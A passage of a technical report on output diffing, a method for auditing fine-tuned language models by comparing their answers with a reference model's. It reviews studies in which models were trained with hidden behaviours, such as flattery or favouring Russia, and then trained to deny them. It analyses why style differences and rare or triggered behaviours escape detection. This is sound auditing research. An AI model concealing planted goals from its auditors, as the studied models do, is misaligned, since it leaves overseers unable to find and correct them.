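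Kempf and colleagues applied output diffing to models with trained-in behaviours, including a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that users are women. A few cases like these can show which differences the method can find, but not how often it finds the differences that are present.

### Agents that search for hidden behaviours

Measuring how often a method recovers planted differences requires many models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess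 when asked, half using only examples of good concealment and half using KTO, which also penalised confessions. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, training data and concealment method.

An investigator agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then talked to each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model judged whether any was right. The team ran this 16 times per model for each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 percent with its best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings of plain text, the model under investigation continued them, and the agent read the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone. This is encouraging for output diffing, which also depends on a broad set of prompts that nobody has to make up on the spot.

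Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, as does allowing 35 chances to match a persona. Flattery and deferring to users who are wrong are well-known weaknesses of chatbots. An agent that always listed both would be correct for 8 of the 56 models, or 14 percent, without talking to any of them.

The way the team planted a behaviour strongly affected how often the agent found it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2 percent on models trained on demonstrations with KTO. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Using tools that read models' internal activity, Szablewski and colleagues also found large differences between training methods, even after matching how often the models showed the quirk. A recall figure from one kind of planted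 model may therefore not hold for another, let alone for changes that arise by accident.

An agent can also have the right evidence and misinterpret it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of test conversations describing this directly, but it interpreted the enthusiasm as flattery and missed the behaviour. Agents with these summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and spent half of those runs following up ideas from the summaries. A list of validated hypotheses could have the same effect on its reader, so a benchmark should score the reader's final conclusion as well as the list.

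None of the 13 sets of tools lets the agent compare the target with the untrained Llama. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its baseline for judging a tool that uses token probabilities is an agent, GPT-5, that can question both a fine-tuned model and its reference model. A grader rates the agent's guess about the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of 33 fine-tuned models in which an agent that also saw differences in internal activity did significantly better than baselines that used only the models' answers. These baselines probably understate what output diffing can do, because an agent that asks a few questions of its own choosing gets far fewer answers than output diffing would use.

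Kocher and colleagues also tested their tool on a model with 52 planted differences, which makes recall easy to calculate. Other researchers had trained a Llama model to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them. The researchers then trained the model to hide these beliefs. The tool compares the two models' token scores on ordinary text and lists the tokens that fine-tuning boosted most often. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that another belief concerns. Switching to Spanish or multilingual text brought out colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish. So this method's recall also depends on the texts it uses, and a related token is only a clue to what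 the belief is.

Sheshadri and colleagues' models would be a good test for output diffing, with Llama before their training as the reference model. They report that Llama already had some questionable habits, and that an agent may report one of those instead of the planted behaviour. Output diffing would remove this problem, because habits that both models share would not appear as differences. At the prices Pope and colleagues paid, 200 hypotheses for each of the 56 models would cost around $1,000, plus the cost of generating the answers.

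A tester would first have to confirm that each model shows its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed theirs more than the untrained Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the AuditBench models, comparing them with the plain Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its gap over the plain model had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If a method failed to find the behaviour in the other six, counting those as misses could make its recall look worse than it is.

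## Differences of style that crowd out differences of substance

Training a model to behave in a new way usually changes how it writes too. Its answers may become shorter, more heavily formatted or more cheerful. These changes can appear in almost every answer, while dangerous advice appears mostly when someone asks for advice.

Models differ in style partly because they pick up the style of their training examples. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier trained to tell which copy had written a text was right 98.9 percent of the time. They also fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which lowered the accuracy of telling those two apart from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing gives 50. Fine-tuning on text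 from another source is therefore likely to change a model's style, whatever the text is about.

Style interferes with output diffing through crowding and leakage. In crowding, hypotheses about style fill the report, or the top of it, and hide a more important difference. In leakage, a false hypothesis about substance, such as "gives careless advice", passes the held-out test because the verifier responds to a difference of style that happens to go with it.

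### Five hypotheses about one model

The clearest case is a Qwen model that Kempf and colleagues examined after it was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning cut its average answer from 496 tokens to 68. The table lists five of their hypotheses about the fine-tuned model. The proposer wrote the first three after reading the answers, and the rival method based on sparse autoencoders produced the last two. The verified frequency difference is calculated from the frequency and the accuracy. Three language models scored the interestingness of each hypothesis from 1 to 5.

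| The fine-tuned model... | Frequency | Accuracy | Verified frequency difference | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| often invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| gives potentially harmful advice, often as a simplified or overconfident solution | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 | 4.33 |
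| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 9.0% | 91.1% | 0.07 | 4.33 |

Sorting the findings by verified frequency difference puts the clearest description of the harm last, and some methods would drop it altogether. VibeCheck, for example, has a cutoff of 0.05, so it would keep the finding about length and discard the one about dangerous advice.

Sorting the hypotheses by accuracy would put the one about harm first, but a worthless hypothesis that applied to only four pairs would also reach 100 percent accuracy by chance one time in sixteen.

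Crowding also matters more when the report has a fixed length. Kempf and colleagues turn every surviving cluster of remarks into a hypothesis, so a large cluster about brevity doesn't remove a small one about harm, though it may distract the reader. Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT compare 35 pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT and one by Claude, and summarize its remarks in five points about each model. The prompt fixed the subjects of those points as tone, word choice, opening lines, content and markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text), so four of the five had to be about style, whatever the answers contained. The content point described ChatGPT's answers as "comprehensive" and Claude's as "focused", which is again largely a difference in length.

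Claude, Grok and Gemini produced much the same list of differences when each read the outputs. Only Claude's list included the fact that Claude's answers acknowledge their limitations, arguably the most substantive difference, where it appeared under tone and opening lines. Even when several models agree, differences of style may have crowded out differences of substance if all the models used the same prompt.

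### When brevity passes for bad advice

The figures for length show how strong leakage could be. Among the 500 held-out pairs, the verifier found the fine-tuned Qwen's answer shorter in 389 and longer in 24, with no clear difference in 87. Suppose the hypothesis is that the fine-tuned Qwen gives more careless advice, when in fact the two models are equally careful. The verifier usually answers "N/A", but in one out of ten of the 413 pairs with a clear difference in length, it picks the shorter answer as the more careless one. It would then decide about 41 pairs, and about 39 of those decisions would agree with the hypothesis. The false hypothesis would have a frequency of 8 percent and an accuracy of 94 percent, just as a rare but real change in behaviour might.

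This also weakens the evidence from the harmful-advice hypothesis's perfect record. Random guessing would almost never get all 17 pairs right, but a verifier that always chose the shorter answer would do so about 36 percent of the time (0.942^17 ≈ 0.36). The count of correct verdicts therefore can't rule out leakage. Leakage is still unlikely here, because the hypothesis mentions only harm, which a short answer hardly suggests, and the developers had trained the model on risky advice.

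The longer wording in the fourth row of the table is more doubtful. It applied to 86 pairs, five times as many, and includes the phrase "simplified or overly confident solution". A 68-token answer will often look simplified next to one of 496 tokens, whatever it recommends. The verifier's instructions also tell it to break each hypothesis into criteria and prefer the answer that meets more of them, so a short answer could win on "simplified" alone. The extra pairs may instead contain milder bad advice, since the hypothesis also covers advice that goes against common best practices. The published figures fit both explanations.

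The hypothesis about invented facts has a different weakness. The instructions forbid the verifier to use outside knowledge, so it can't check a date or a dosage. It has to rely on signs such as contradictions with the prompt or precise details with no support. It probably didn't respond to length, since a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be false, but it might have responded to a confident tone. Only a fact-check would show whether the fine-tuned model makes more mistakes.

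Differences in substance can also look like differences in style. Dunlap and colleagues warn that people may seem to prefer a model for its engaging manner when they actually prefer its accuracy, because accurate answers can come across as more engaging.

### When the style is the finding

When Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a September 2025 preview, most of their published examples concerned formatting. The preview used many more tables and wrote equations in LaTeX in 11.1 percent of its answers, compared with 5.2 percent for the stable version. The hypothesis that the preview structures answers with headings and distinct sections applied to 87.4 percent of pairs with an accuracy of 70 percent, a verified frequency difference of 0.35. The stable version more often wrote continuous prose.

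Nobody outside Google has a full list of what changed between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell whether formatting crowded out other differences. Both methods found mainly formatting differences, as did a third that compares token probabilities, which suggests that the versions differ in little else. But all three were applied to answers to the same kind of everyday prompts, where frequent differences would dominate anyway. The proposer's hypotheses averaged 63.4 percent accuracy, compared with more than 87 percent for the fine-tuned models in the same study, so many of the hypotheses hardly separated the two versions.

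Some users need a list of formatting changes. If a company's app shows answers as plain text, about one in seven of the preview's answers would contain rows of vertical bars. Kempf and colleagues describe these changes as previously undocumented, so a customer would not have read about them in advance.

Style also affects which model people choose, so Dunlap and colleagues built a system to find differences in style. In their data from Chatbot Arena, Llama-3-70B won 57 percent of the comparisons on writing and conversation but only 44 percent of those on science, mathematics and programming. Humour and emotional expression were associated with more votes in the first group and fewer in the second, where voters cared most about careful reasoning. A friendlier model could therefore be better for a company that offers help with wedding speeches and worse for one that offers help with statistics.

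One way to separate style from substance is to ask whether someone could rewrite either answer to look like the other without adding or removing information. A table of train times can become a paragraph and back, so that difference is purely one of style. But nobody can turn a 68-token answer back into a 496-token one without adding information, so extreme brevity is partly a matter of substance. If the missing 428 tokens included a warning about debt, the shorter answer is worse advice. Hedging is also partly a matter of substance, because removing "this may not suit everyone" changes the claim.

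Even formatting can affect content. In an example from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a user asks ChatGPT for cheeses that could replace Brie in a recipe, and it gives a numbered list of five. When the prompt also asks for plain text without lists or bold type, it gives two.

### Asking for content and scoring interest

The simplest way to keep style from crowding out substance is to tell the proposer to prefer content to style, as Pope and colleagues do with GPT-5. The resulting summaries focus on content. For the Llama copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the main themes are staying on topic, accepting human oversight, and honesty. But Pope and colleagues used the instruction throughout their main experiments, so we can't tell from the results how much of this focus is due to it. Having GPT-5 write all 200 hypotheses again without the instruction would test this for about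 $8, plus the cost of checking them.

The instruction applies only to the proposer, so it doesn't reduce leakage in the verifier. A proposer that ignored form completely could also miss a useful clue. Pope and colleagues found that the Llama copy with ten edited facts often turned conversations into something like a questionnaire, with rating scales and diagnostic labels. They suspect this came from the question format of the edits.

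VibeCheck's later rounds can also help get past the obvious differences, because they return to pairs that the existing axes failed to separate. If length were the only axis so far, a later round on the Qwen answers would set aside the 389 pairs that can be told apart by their shorter answer, leaving 111. If the harmful answers are as likely to be short as any others, about four of the 17 would be among those 111, and a round that reads 20 pairs would include fewer than one of them on average. Later rounds would therefore stop finding length without making the harm much easier to find.

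Kempf and colleagues deal with crowding after the proposer has finished, by scoring how interesting each hypothesis is. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each rate it from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the three ratings. The raters must assume the hypothesis is true and consider its impact, novelty and precision, and whether it suggests a next step. They mark down differences that are "purely stylistic (unless clearly impactful)".

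This worked well against formatting. The hypotheses about tables and headings averaged 1.0, so all three raters must have given them the lowest score. But the raters didn't know whether the reader runs an app that displays plain text, in which case the exception for impact should have applied.

The scores are less convincing for the Qwen model. The hypothesis about invented facts got 3.33, the plain statement about harmful advice got 2.67, and the two wordings from the sparse autoencoder method got 4.33. Three of these hypotheses concern the same misbehaviour, and one of them got the top score even though half of it is about words like "and" and "to". The scoring rules reward precise statements with clear conditions, so a blunt one like "gives harmful advice" loses points for vagueness. Kempf and colleagues suggest that describing harm in terms of shortcuts or simplified solutions makes it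 sound more interesting. They find the rankings informative but the absolute scores hard to interpret. Here, however, the ranking changes with the wording. Since the raters assume that every hypothesis is true, their scores do not protect against leakage.

Reporting style and substance in separate lists, each with its own ranking, would be simpler than adjusting the scoring formula. A finding about tables then couldn't displace one about dangerous advice, and a customer who cares about tables could still find it. A person or a model would have to sort the hypotheses, and borderline cases such as brevity should probably go in both lists. Multiplying the scores by accuracy would put the plain harm hypothesis, at 2.67, above those about invented facts (2.37) and brevity (1.57), but multiplying by the verified frequency difference would put it last again. Choosing a formula after seeing which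 finding matters also doesn't test the formula.

### Matching the length

Fixing leakage requires changing what the verifier compares. If the verifier mistakes short answers for careless ones, the tester can compare answers of similar length and see whether the hypothesis still holds. Kempf and colleagues report no such comparison for the Qwen model, and their 500 held-out pairs would not have been enough for one. Only 87 pairs had no clear difference in length, and at a rate of 3.4 percent, about three of those would contain harmful advice. Finding 17 pairs of similar length that contain harmful advice would take nearly 2,900 new prompts. These pairs would also come from unusual prompts that the reference model answers briefly.

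Cutting both answers at the same length is easier but can create a new cue. At the 112-token limit that Pope and colleagues use, the fine-tuned Qwen would usually finish its answer, while the reference model would often stop mid-sentence. A false hypothesis such as "is more decisive" could pass because only one answer reached a conclusion. Removing a part that only one model writes may be safer. Pope and colleagues let the Llama copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning write up to 196 tokens of reasoning before its answer, then deleted the reasoning before the comparison.

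The tester can also ask both models to be brief. Sun and colleagues told four open models of similar size, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words. A classifier trained on the new answers still identified the model 93.0 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent without the instruction and 25 percent for guessing. Asking for plain text instead lowered accuracy to 91.4 percent. So models still write differently when their answers are equally short, and a proposer would have plenty of other differences to report. The instruction also changes the test, because a reference model with only 100 words may leave out the warnings that made its answers more careful.

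A developer can instead match the style during training. For example, they could fine-tune a second copy of Qwen on sound financial advice of the same length and format as the risky advice, and use that copy as the reference model. Both copies should then write short answers, leaving the quality of the advice as the main difference. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice in their study of emergent misalignment, but they did so to compare misbehaviour, not to give the copies' outputs to a proposer. None of the output-diffing studies covered here tested this control, and outside auditors couldn't use it without access to the training data.

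### Rewriting both sides in one style

Another language model could also rewrite every answer in a neutral style before the proposer and the verifier see it. Sun and colleagues did only the rewriting step, and their aim was to find out what makes models recognisable. They trained classifiers on different versions of the same answers to identify which of five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a text. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

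| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with all words replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by GPT-4o mini | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by GPT-4o mini | 58.1% |

The models remain easy to identify after their outputs are paraphrased or translated. In a second set of results in the same paper, identification accuracy is somewhat higher for the same rewriting model, including 63.7 percent for summaries. For summaries by a small Qwen model, it is 71.5 percent.

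Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an answer helps identify the model more than its exact words do, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They asked for paraphrases that kept the meaning, and a paraphrase of a long answer with nine examples will normally also be long and have nine examples. The paraphrases keep the amount of detail, the order of points and the habit of opening with background, which many people would call style. The one-paragraph summary removes more of this, so the remaining accuracy in identifying the model is better evidence of different content, though a summary may still reflect how much detail the original had.

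In output diffing, paraphrasing would therefore probably leave most of the stylistic differences in place. Summarising looks more promising, but a classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model can pick up patterns that a proposer reading 20 or 1,000 would miss. None of these studies compared a proposer's hypotheses before and after the answers were rewritten, so it is unknown how rewriting affects the crowding out of substantive differences by stylistic ones.

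Rewriting could also damage the differences that the tester is looking for. GPT-4o mini might soften dangerous advice, correct an invented fact or add a warning. A 496-token answer from the reference model could also lose its warnings when cut to a paragraph, while a 68-token answer from the other model would need hardly any cutting, so the reference model would look more careless than it is. A tester could check for such damage by adding a known harmful sentence to some answers before rewriting and counting how many of those sentences remain.

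### Testing one clause at a time

The last remedy is to split the hypothesis into parts and leave the answers unchanged. The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment in which Pope and colleagues shortened six hypotheses by hand. Two of the shortened hypotheses separated the models much less well than the originals had. Some of the deleted clauses had therefore helped the verifier, but the experiment doesn't show which ones or whether they concerned style.

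The tester can delete one clause of a hypothesis and see whether accuracy falls, or test each clause alone. Deleting clauses can mislead when the traits they describe occur together. Suppose a hypothesis reads "gives shorter answers and cites fewer sources", and the shorter answers are also the ones with fewer sources. The verifier can then do about as well with either half, so removing one changes little and both seem unimportant. If each half is tested alone, both pass even if only length has changed. Running both tests takes more verifier calls, but the increase is modest. With Kempf and colleagues' verifier, testing three clauses from each of 40 hypotheses on 500 pairs would take 6,000 calls instead of 2,000.

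The tester could split the doubtful hypothesis about Qwen, which applied to 86 pairs, into "presents advice as a simplified solution" and "gives advice that goes against common best practices." If the first applied to most of the 86 pairs and the second to about 17, brevity would probably explain the rest. If the second applied to most of them, the fine-tuned model would be giving bad advice about five times as often as the plain hypothesis suggested. Splitting doesn't help, though, if the verifier misreads a single clause, for example by mistaking brevity for carelessness.

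## Rare behaviours and behaviours that need a trigger

Output diffing misses some differences because the answers contain few or no examples of them. A fine-tuned model might give dangerous advice once in ten thousand answers, or only when a question mentions insulin. Detection power, the probability that output diffing proposes and then confirms a real difference, depends on how often the behaviour occurs and how many answers the proposer and the verifier read.

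Pope and colleagues calculate how large an AUC their test can detect, but none of the output-diffing studies calculates how detection power falls as a behaviour becomes rarer. The calculations below are therefore original to this report and use the sizes of the published experiments.

### The first sighting

A behaviour's overall rate $p$ is the share of prompts that can bring it out, $s$, times the rate at which it appears in answers to those prompts, $r$:

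$$p = s \times r$$

If one prompt in 100 is about medication, and the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 answers to such prompts, the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a tester collects $n$ answers, each to a new prompt. Each answer lacks the behaviour with probability $1 - p$, so the chance of at least one example is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 answers on average, a set of 1,000 answers has a 9.5 percent chance of containing an example. For a 95 percent chance, a tester needs about 30,000 answers, or about $3/p$ for a rare behaviour with rate $p$. If 1,000 answers contain no example, the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but it could still be 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

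If no prompt contains the trigger, $s$ is zero and the tester will never see the behaviour, however many answers they collect. The planted persona that supports gun rights had a mild form of trigger, since Gemini expressed it only when the question was relevant. Triggers can also arise by accident. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes one in the open model Tulu-3, which learned to add a stock phrase after mathematics prompts in a certain format.

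### From a sighting to a hypothesis

Pope and colleagues' proposer reads 20 answers from each model per group of prompts. The Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice in 3.4 percent of its answers, so the chance that 20 answers contain no example is $0.966^{20}$, or 50 percent. About half of 200 groups would include an example, but in most of those it would be only one answer among the 20. The proposer writes only one hypothesis per group, and a difference in length or tone that runs through all 20 answers is an easier choice.

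Kempf and colleagues have the proposer read one pair at a time, so it doesn't have to notice one dangerous answer among 19 harmless ones. But the clustering software then sets aside any of the proposer's remarks that don't fit into a cluster. The paper doesn't give the minimum cluster size, but a common default is five remarks. If a behaviour appears in 0.2 percent of pairs, 1,000 pairs contain two cases on average, and the chance of five or more is about 5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 4,600 pairs, three times as many as for a single case. The harmful advice in the Qwen experiment was common enough to avoid this problem, with about 34 cases expected in 1,000 pairs.

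These figures assume that the proposer notices every case and that its remarks about them are similar enough to fall into one cluster. A remark about skipping insulin and one about hiding income from the tax office might end up in different clusters, even if both behaviours come from the same change in the model.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a language model can read rare cases without reporting them. The researchers planted ten texts with an odd combination of features among 990 texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The combinations included Croatian text full of emoji, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinion in an academic tone. They gave all 1,000 texts to a language model at once and asked for up to ten correlations between different features, "even if small". Across ten shuffles of the texts, the model found the planted combination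 in some orders and missed it in others, even at a temperature of zero.

The next test used 10,000 texts, divided into ten batches of 1,000, and varied the share of planted texts. The table shows in how many of the ten batches the model reported the planted combination. The texts about economics appear twice because they combine the topic with both a tone and a political slant.

| Planted combination | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1.0% planted |
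|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emoji | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 1 percent, each batch held about ten planted texts. By the sighting formula, a batch had a more than 99.99 percent chance of containing at least one, yet the model reported the Croatian texts in one batch out of ten. Reading more batches helps, since every planted combination was reported in at least one batch at rates of 0.5 percent and above. But ten batches can also produce 100 reported combinations, and someone would have to recognise the planted one among them.

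This task differs from output diffing because the model searched one collection for features that occur together, while a proposer compares two collections and can use the contrast. The model also read 1,000 texts at a time, far more than any proposer described so far. Even so, the chance that the answers contain an example of a behaviour is only an upper limit on the chance that the proposer reports it.

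### Confirming a rare difference

A verifier that scores one answer at a time has great trouble with rare behaviours. Suppose version B shows a behaviour in a share $p$ of its answers and version A never does. A perfect verifier would give every answer with the behaviour a higher score than any other answer. When a tester pairs one answer from each version, B's answer shows the behaviour with probability $p$ and wins. Otherwise the two answers are equally ordinary, and B's wins half the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore

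$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

For a behaviour in 3.4 percent of answers, that is 0.517, where guessing gives 0.5.

Pope and colleagues provide a formula for the number of judgments, $N$, needed to detect an AUC of a given size. If the models don't differ and no two scores tie, the measured AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{3N}$. Let $z_1$ be the number of standard errors that the significance threshold requires, and $z_2$ the extra margin for the desired chance of success. Then

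$$N \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{3 \times \text{gap}^2}$$

where the gap is the AUC minus 0.5. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of success, $z_1$ is 1.645 and $z_2$ is 0.842. A gap of 0.017 then requires about 7,100 judgments, half of them on each model's answers.

Most of this number is the cost of noise from ordinary answers. If the verifier gives one ordinary answer 45 and another 55 for no good reason, those scores blur a difference that rests on 3.4 percent of one model's texts. A verifier that gave every ordinary answer exactly the same score would remove the noise. The required number would then be about

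$$N \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,(2-p)}{p}$$

or about 360 for the same behaviour. In 360 judgments, 180 concern version B's answers, and about six of those would show the behaviour. If the behaviour had nothing to do with the model, six examples would all come from B only once in 64 tries.

| Rate in version B | Highest possible AUC | Judgments needed if ordinary answers get varied scores | Judgments needed if they all get the same score |
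|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.600 | 210 | 60 |
| 10% | 0.550 | 820 | 120 |
| 3.4% | 0.517 | 7,100 | 360 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 82,000 | 1,200 |

Halving the rate quadruples the number of judgments needed if the scores of ordinary answers vary, but only doubles it if they don't. Pope and colleagues don't report how often their verifier's scores tie, so the right number for their method lies between the two columns. It is probably closer to the larger one, since a verifier scoring from 0 to 100 will seldom give every ordinary answer the same score.

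They used between 80 and 400 judgments per hypothesis. The table also assumes a single hypothesis. For a test of 135 hypotheses, they suggest planning with a strict threshold of 0.05/135, about 0.00037. At that threshold, a 3.4 percent behaviour needs about 20,500 judgments if the scores vary and 1,000 if they are identical. Testing 200 hypotheses with 7,100 judgments each would take 1.4 million answers. They generated between 16,000 and 82,000 for each pair of models and collection of prompts.

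By the paper's calculation, 400 judgments can establish an AUC of 0.598 or more at the strict threshold, and 80 judgments can establish an AUC of 0.719 or more. With varied scores, a single behaviour would have to appear in about 20 percent of a group's answers to reach the lower figure and 44 percent to reach the higher one. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient when many hypotheses pass. In the case studies, the weakest hypotheses that passed had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.62. A behaviour that appears in fewer than 14 percent of a group's answers cannot reach even 0.57.

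Grouping prompts by subject can make a rare behaviour easier to detect, because detection depends on the behaviour's rate within the group. Suppose harmful advice appears in 3.4 percent of all answers, but only in response to questions about money, which are 6.8 percent of the prompts. If the money questions form their own group, half of the model's answers in that group are harmful. The highest possible AUC rises to 0.75, and about 95 judgments are enough even at the strict threshold. Grouping doesn't help with a trigger that appears in prompts on many subjects, such as a spelling mistake or a polite tone.

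Pairs of answers suit rare behaviours better because the verifier in Kempf and colleagues' method can reply "N/A", so pairs that don't show the behaviour add little noise. In their 500 held-out pairs, a behaviour with a rate of 1 percent would appear about five times, and random guessing would get all five right with a probability of 1 in 32. To remain significant after a strict correction for 40 hypotheses, the behaviour would need ten correct verdicts out of ten, which means a rate of about 2 percent.

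That calculation assumes a verifier that raises no false alarms. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags 1 percent of each model's harmless answers as dangerous advice, and that version B really gives such advice in 0.1 percent of its answers. It would flag 1.1 percent of B's answers and 1.0 percent of A's. Telling those rates apart takes about 130,000 answers from each model, compared with 6,200 for a verifier without false alarms. For rare behaviours, a stricter verifier therefore helps more than a larger sample, even if it misses some real cases.

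Pope and colleagues note that, with a fixed budget, testing more hypotheses also leaves fewer judgments for each. Doubling the judgments per hypothesis reduces the smallest detectable gap by only 29 percent. They acknowledge that rare failures "may be missed" because they examine typical answers.

### The model that assumes its user is a woman

Kempf and colleagues tested output diffing on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9b that one of them, Bartosz Cywiński, had fine-tuned with others to assume that the user is a woman. The proposer and the rival method based on sparse autoencoders both missed this assumption, but found that the fine-tuned model writes shorter answers, repeats itself and invents facts. The hypothesis about shorter answers applied to 83 percent of held-out pairs and was right in 97.3 percent of those. These differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

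The team first checked whether the fine-tuning had worked, and the model did make the assumption when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each of their 1,000 everyday prompts from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 prompts scored 4 or 5.

For each of those 57, they collected 200 answers from each model and had a language model judge whether each answer assumed a female user. Both models did so in fewer than 7 percent of answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Here $s$ was 0.057 and $r$ at most 0.07, so $p$ was at most 0.4 percent. A sample with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would contain at most about four such answers, and the reference model's sample about as many.

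A larger sample didn't change the result. From 19,855 everyday prompts, the team selected the 513 that Claude had scored 5 and repeated the comparison with a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The reference model assumed a female user about as often as the fine-tuned model, or slightly more often. Even 30,000 answers would not have helped, because the two models barely differed on these prompts.

One published example suggests a reason. The prompt asks for a travel guide article on staying safe in Morocco, and 30 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers included something like "As a woman, be especially mindful". The article is meant for the guide's readers, so the prompt is a poor test of what the model assumes about the person asking. A question about what to wear would be a much better test, but few people in the collection seem to have asked a chatbot anything similar.

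Kempf and colleagues see the case as a limit of any method that uses only answers, and suggest that access to the model's internal activity might have revealed the assumption. But the behaviour does appear in answers when a prompt calls for it, as the wedding question does, so the choice of prompts explains the failure better than the lack of internal access. They also expect that output diffing might find the behaviour with prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender, though a tester who knew to choose such prompts would already have guessed it.

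### Prompts that follow the evidence

One remedy is to base new prompts on earlier answers. Pope and colleagues propose this as future work. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes a working version, in which an investigator language model writes its own prompts for both models.

Each run begins with one of 50 varied seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku or a question about boiling eggs. The investigator has ten turns. In each turn it can send prompts and request up to five answers at a time from each model, then use the answers to choose the next prompts. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails. It ends the run by reporting one difference or none.

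Google DeepMind tested the investigator on behaviours with triggers. A separate model checked every prompt, and only if the trigger was present did the software add a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French or never to use the letter "e". The triggers varied in how many of the 50 seed prompts contained them:

| Trigger | Seed prompts that contain it |
|---|---|
| Written in English | 50 |
| Under 30 words | 50 |
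| A direct command | 34 |
| A number | 22 |
| Quotation marks | 6 |
| Mentions an animal | 4 |
| Spelling errors | 0 |

The investigator often solved these tests fully or in part. For example, it found that one model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, although only six seed prompts contained them. In another test, the trigger was a spelling error and the behaviour was British spelling. One run instead reported that the models describe themselves differently when asked whether they are Gemini, which earned no points.

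The investigator was generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. In a related test, the software changed how one model indented Python code, but only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The investigator found the unusual indentation but reported that it applied to Python code in general. Google DeepMind warns against reading much into this pattern, since it may depend on which triggers and behaviours the team chose. If the pattern holds, it would matter in practice because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how many users a behaviour will affect.

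An investigator that writes its own prompts can raise $s$, and with it the rate that the sample-size formulas depend on. After one strange answer about insulin, it can send twenty more prompts about insulin. Finding the first strange answer is still harder. If each turn sends one prompt, 50 runs collect at most 2,500 answers from each model, which gives a 22 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The investigator does better only if it writes prompts that make the behaviour more likely.

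Google DeepMind also tried the investigator on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, and none of its findings concerned gender. It reported that the model gives short, plain answers and, in safety-critical situations, no longer introduces itself as an AI. The team attributes the failure to the fine-tuned model, which had several other, more noticeable differences. But ordinary fine-tuning can also have noticeable side effects, so an investigator that stops at the most noticeable difference would have the same trouble in a real audit.

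Choosing prompts after seeing answers also makes chance findings more likely, because the investigator can keep trying until something looks odd. Google DeepMind checked for this by comparing identical models and found a low rate of false findings. The team expects that testing each hypothesis in a separate run would lower that rate further. Pope and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues don't report a comparison of identical models.

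Prompts chosen to bring out a behaviour also can't show how common it is, because they measure only $r$. To estimate how many users would encounter the behaviour, a tester needs $s$ as well, which means counting how many everyday prompts resemble the chosen ones.

### Asking the same question again

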